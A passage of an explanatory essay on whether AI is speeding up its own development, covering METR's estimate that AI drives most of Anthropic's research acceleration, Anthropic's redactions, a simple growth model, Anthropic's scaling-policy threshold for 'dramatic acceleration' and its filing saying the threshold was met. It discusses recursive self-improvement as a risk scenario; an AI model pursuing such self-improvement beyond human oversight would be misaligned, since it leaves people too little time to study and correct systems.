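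METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The AI mostly assisted people, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training.

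The estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It could also soon be out of date if AI takes over more of the research. Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

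The public has to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR was also unable to share forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders would most need the missing evidence to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

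A doubling in pace doesn't show that a is greater than b. Anthropic's researchers got much better tools within a year, and a rise in research effort speeds up progress whatever the value of b. If a is 0.6, a 3.2-fold rise in effort doubles the speed of progress. If effort then stopped growing, progress would gradually slow again as the remaining problems got harder. Researchers would need to track the gains over several generations of models to tell a one-time boost from a self-reinforcing process.

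The result counts against the most pessimistic view of computing power, in which chips are already the scarce resource and researchers can never substitute for them. If that were true, better AI assistance should hardly have helped. But METR ruled out only faster growth in the computing power used for training, so the company may also have had more computing power for experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

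Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes Good's missing premise, that each step will keep making the next one faster.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI to progress twice as fast as it would without significant help from AI, and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

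Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If effective computing power would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, not 18-fold. According to the policy, this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs need not double the rate of progress. In the growth model, doubling the inputs fails to double the rate whenever a is less than 1.

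In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The decision did not rest on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, although the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model, while the filing concerned the company's expected progress.

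It makes sense to act on a forecast, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not yet been crossed.

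The announcement is weaker evidence about the future than METR's measurement. Anthropic knows more about its next models than outsiders do, but Zinner points out that the company doesn't specify in the filing which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

### Faster progress at what?

Even if self-improvement were clearly accelerating, machines might not be about to exceed the brain in every respect. Good assumed a machine that was better than people at everything from the start, but a real self-improvement loop needs only a system that is very good at AI research. Much of that research consists of programming and measurements that a computer can check. Such a system could make rapid progress in AI research while robots still failed at physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

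Better AI researchers might well invent methods that let robots learn from fewer attempts, though they would still have to test them on real machines. More efficient software also reduces the number of operations a task requires, but reducing the energy a chip uses for each operation would take new hardware.

The growth model is also less informative about ability than about cost. If software becomes a thousand times more efficient, a company can run a thousand times as many copies of the same system, but each copy is no more capable than before. The company could use the savings to train a better model instead, but Genewein and colleagues leave open how much better it would be. Abilities might grow in proportion to effective computing power, or each further step might need ten times as much computing power as the last.

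Machines could also overtake the brain without any acceleration, because the brain changes little from one decade to the next. Even if self-improvement runs down, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 20 years. The pace matters more for how much time people have to prepare than for whether machines overtake the brain. If self-improvement runs down, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes about three and a half years, long enough to study one generation of systems before the next arrives. If it accelerates, that doubling takes about six months, or less than a month if full automation makes the process eight times faster.
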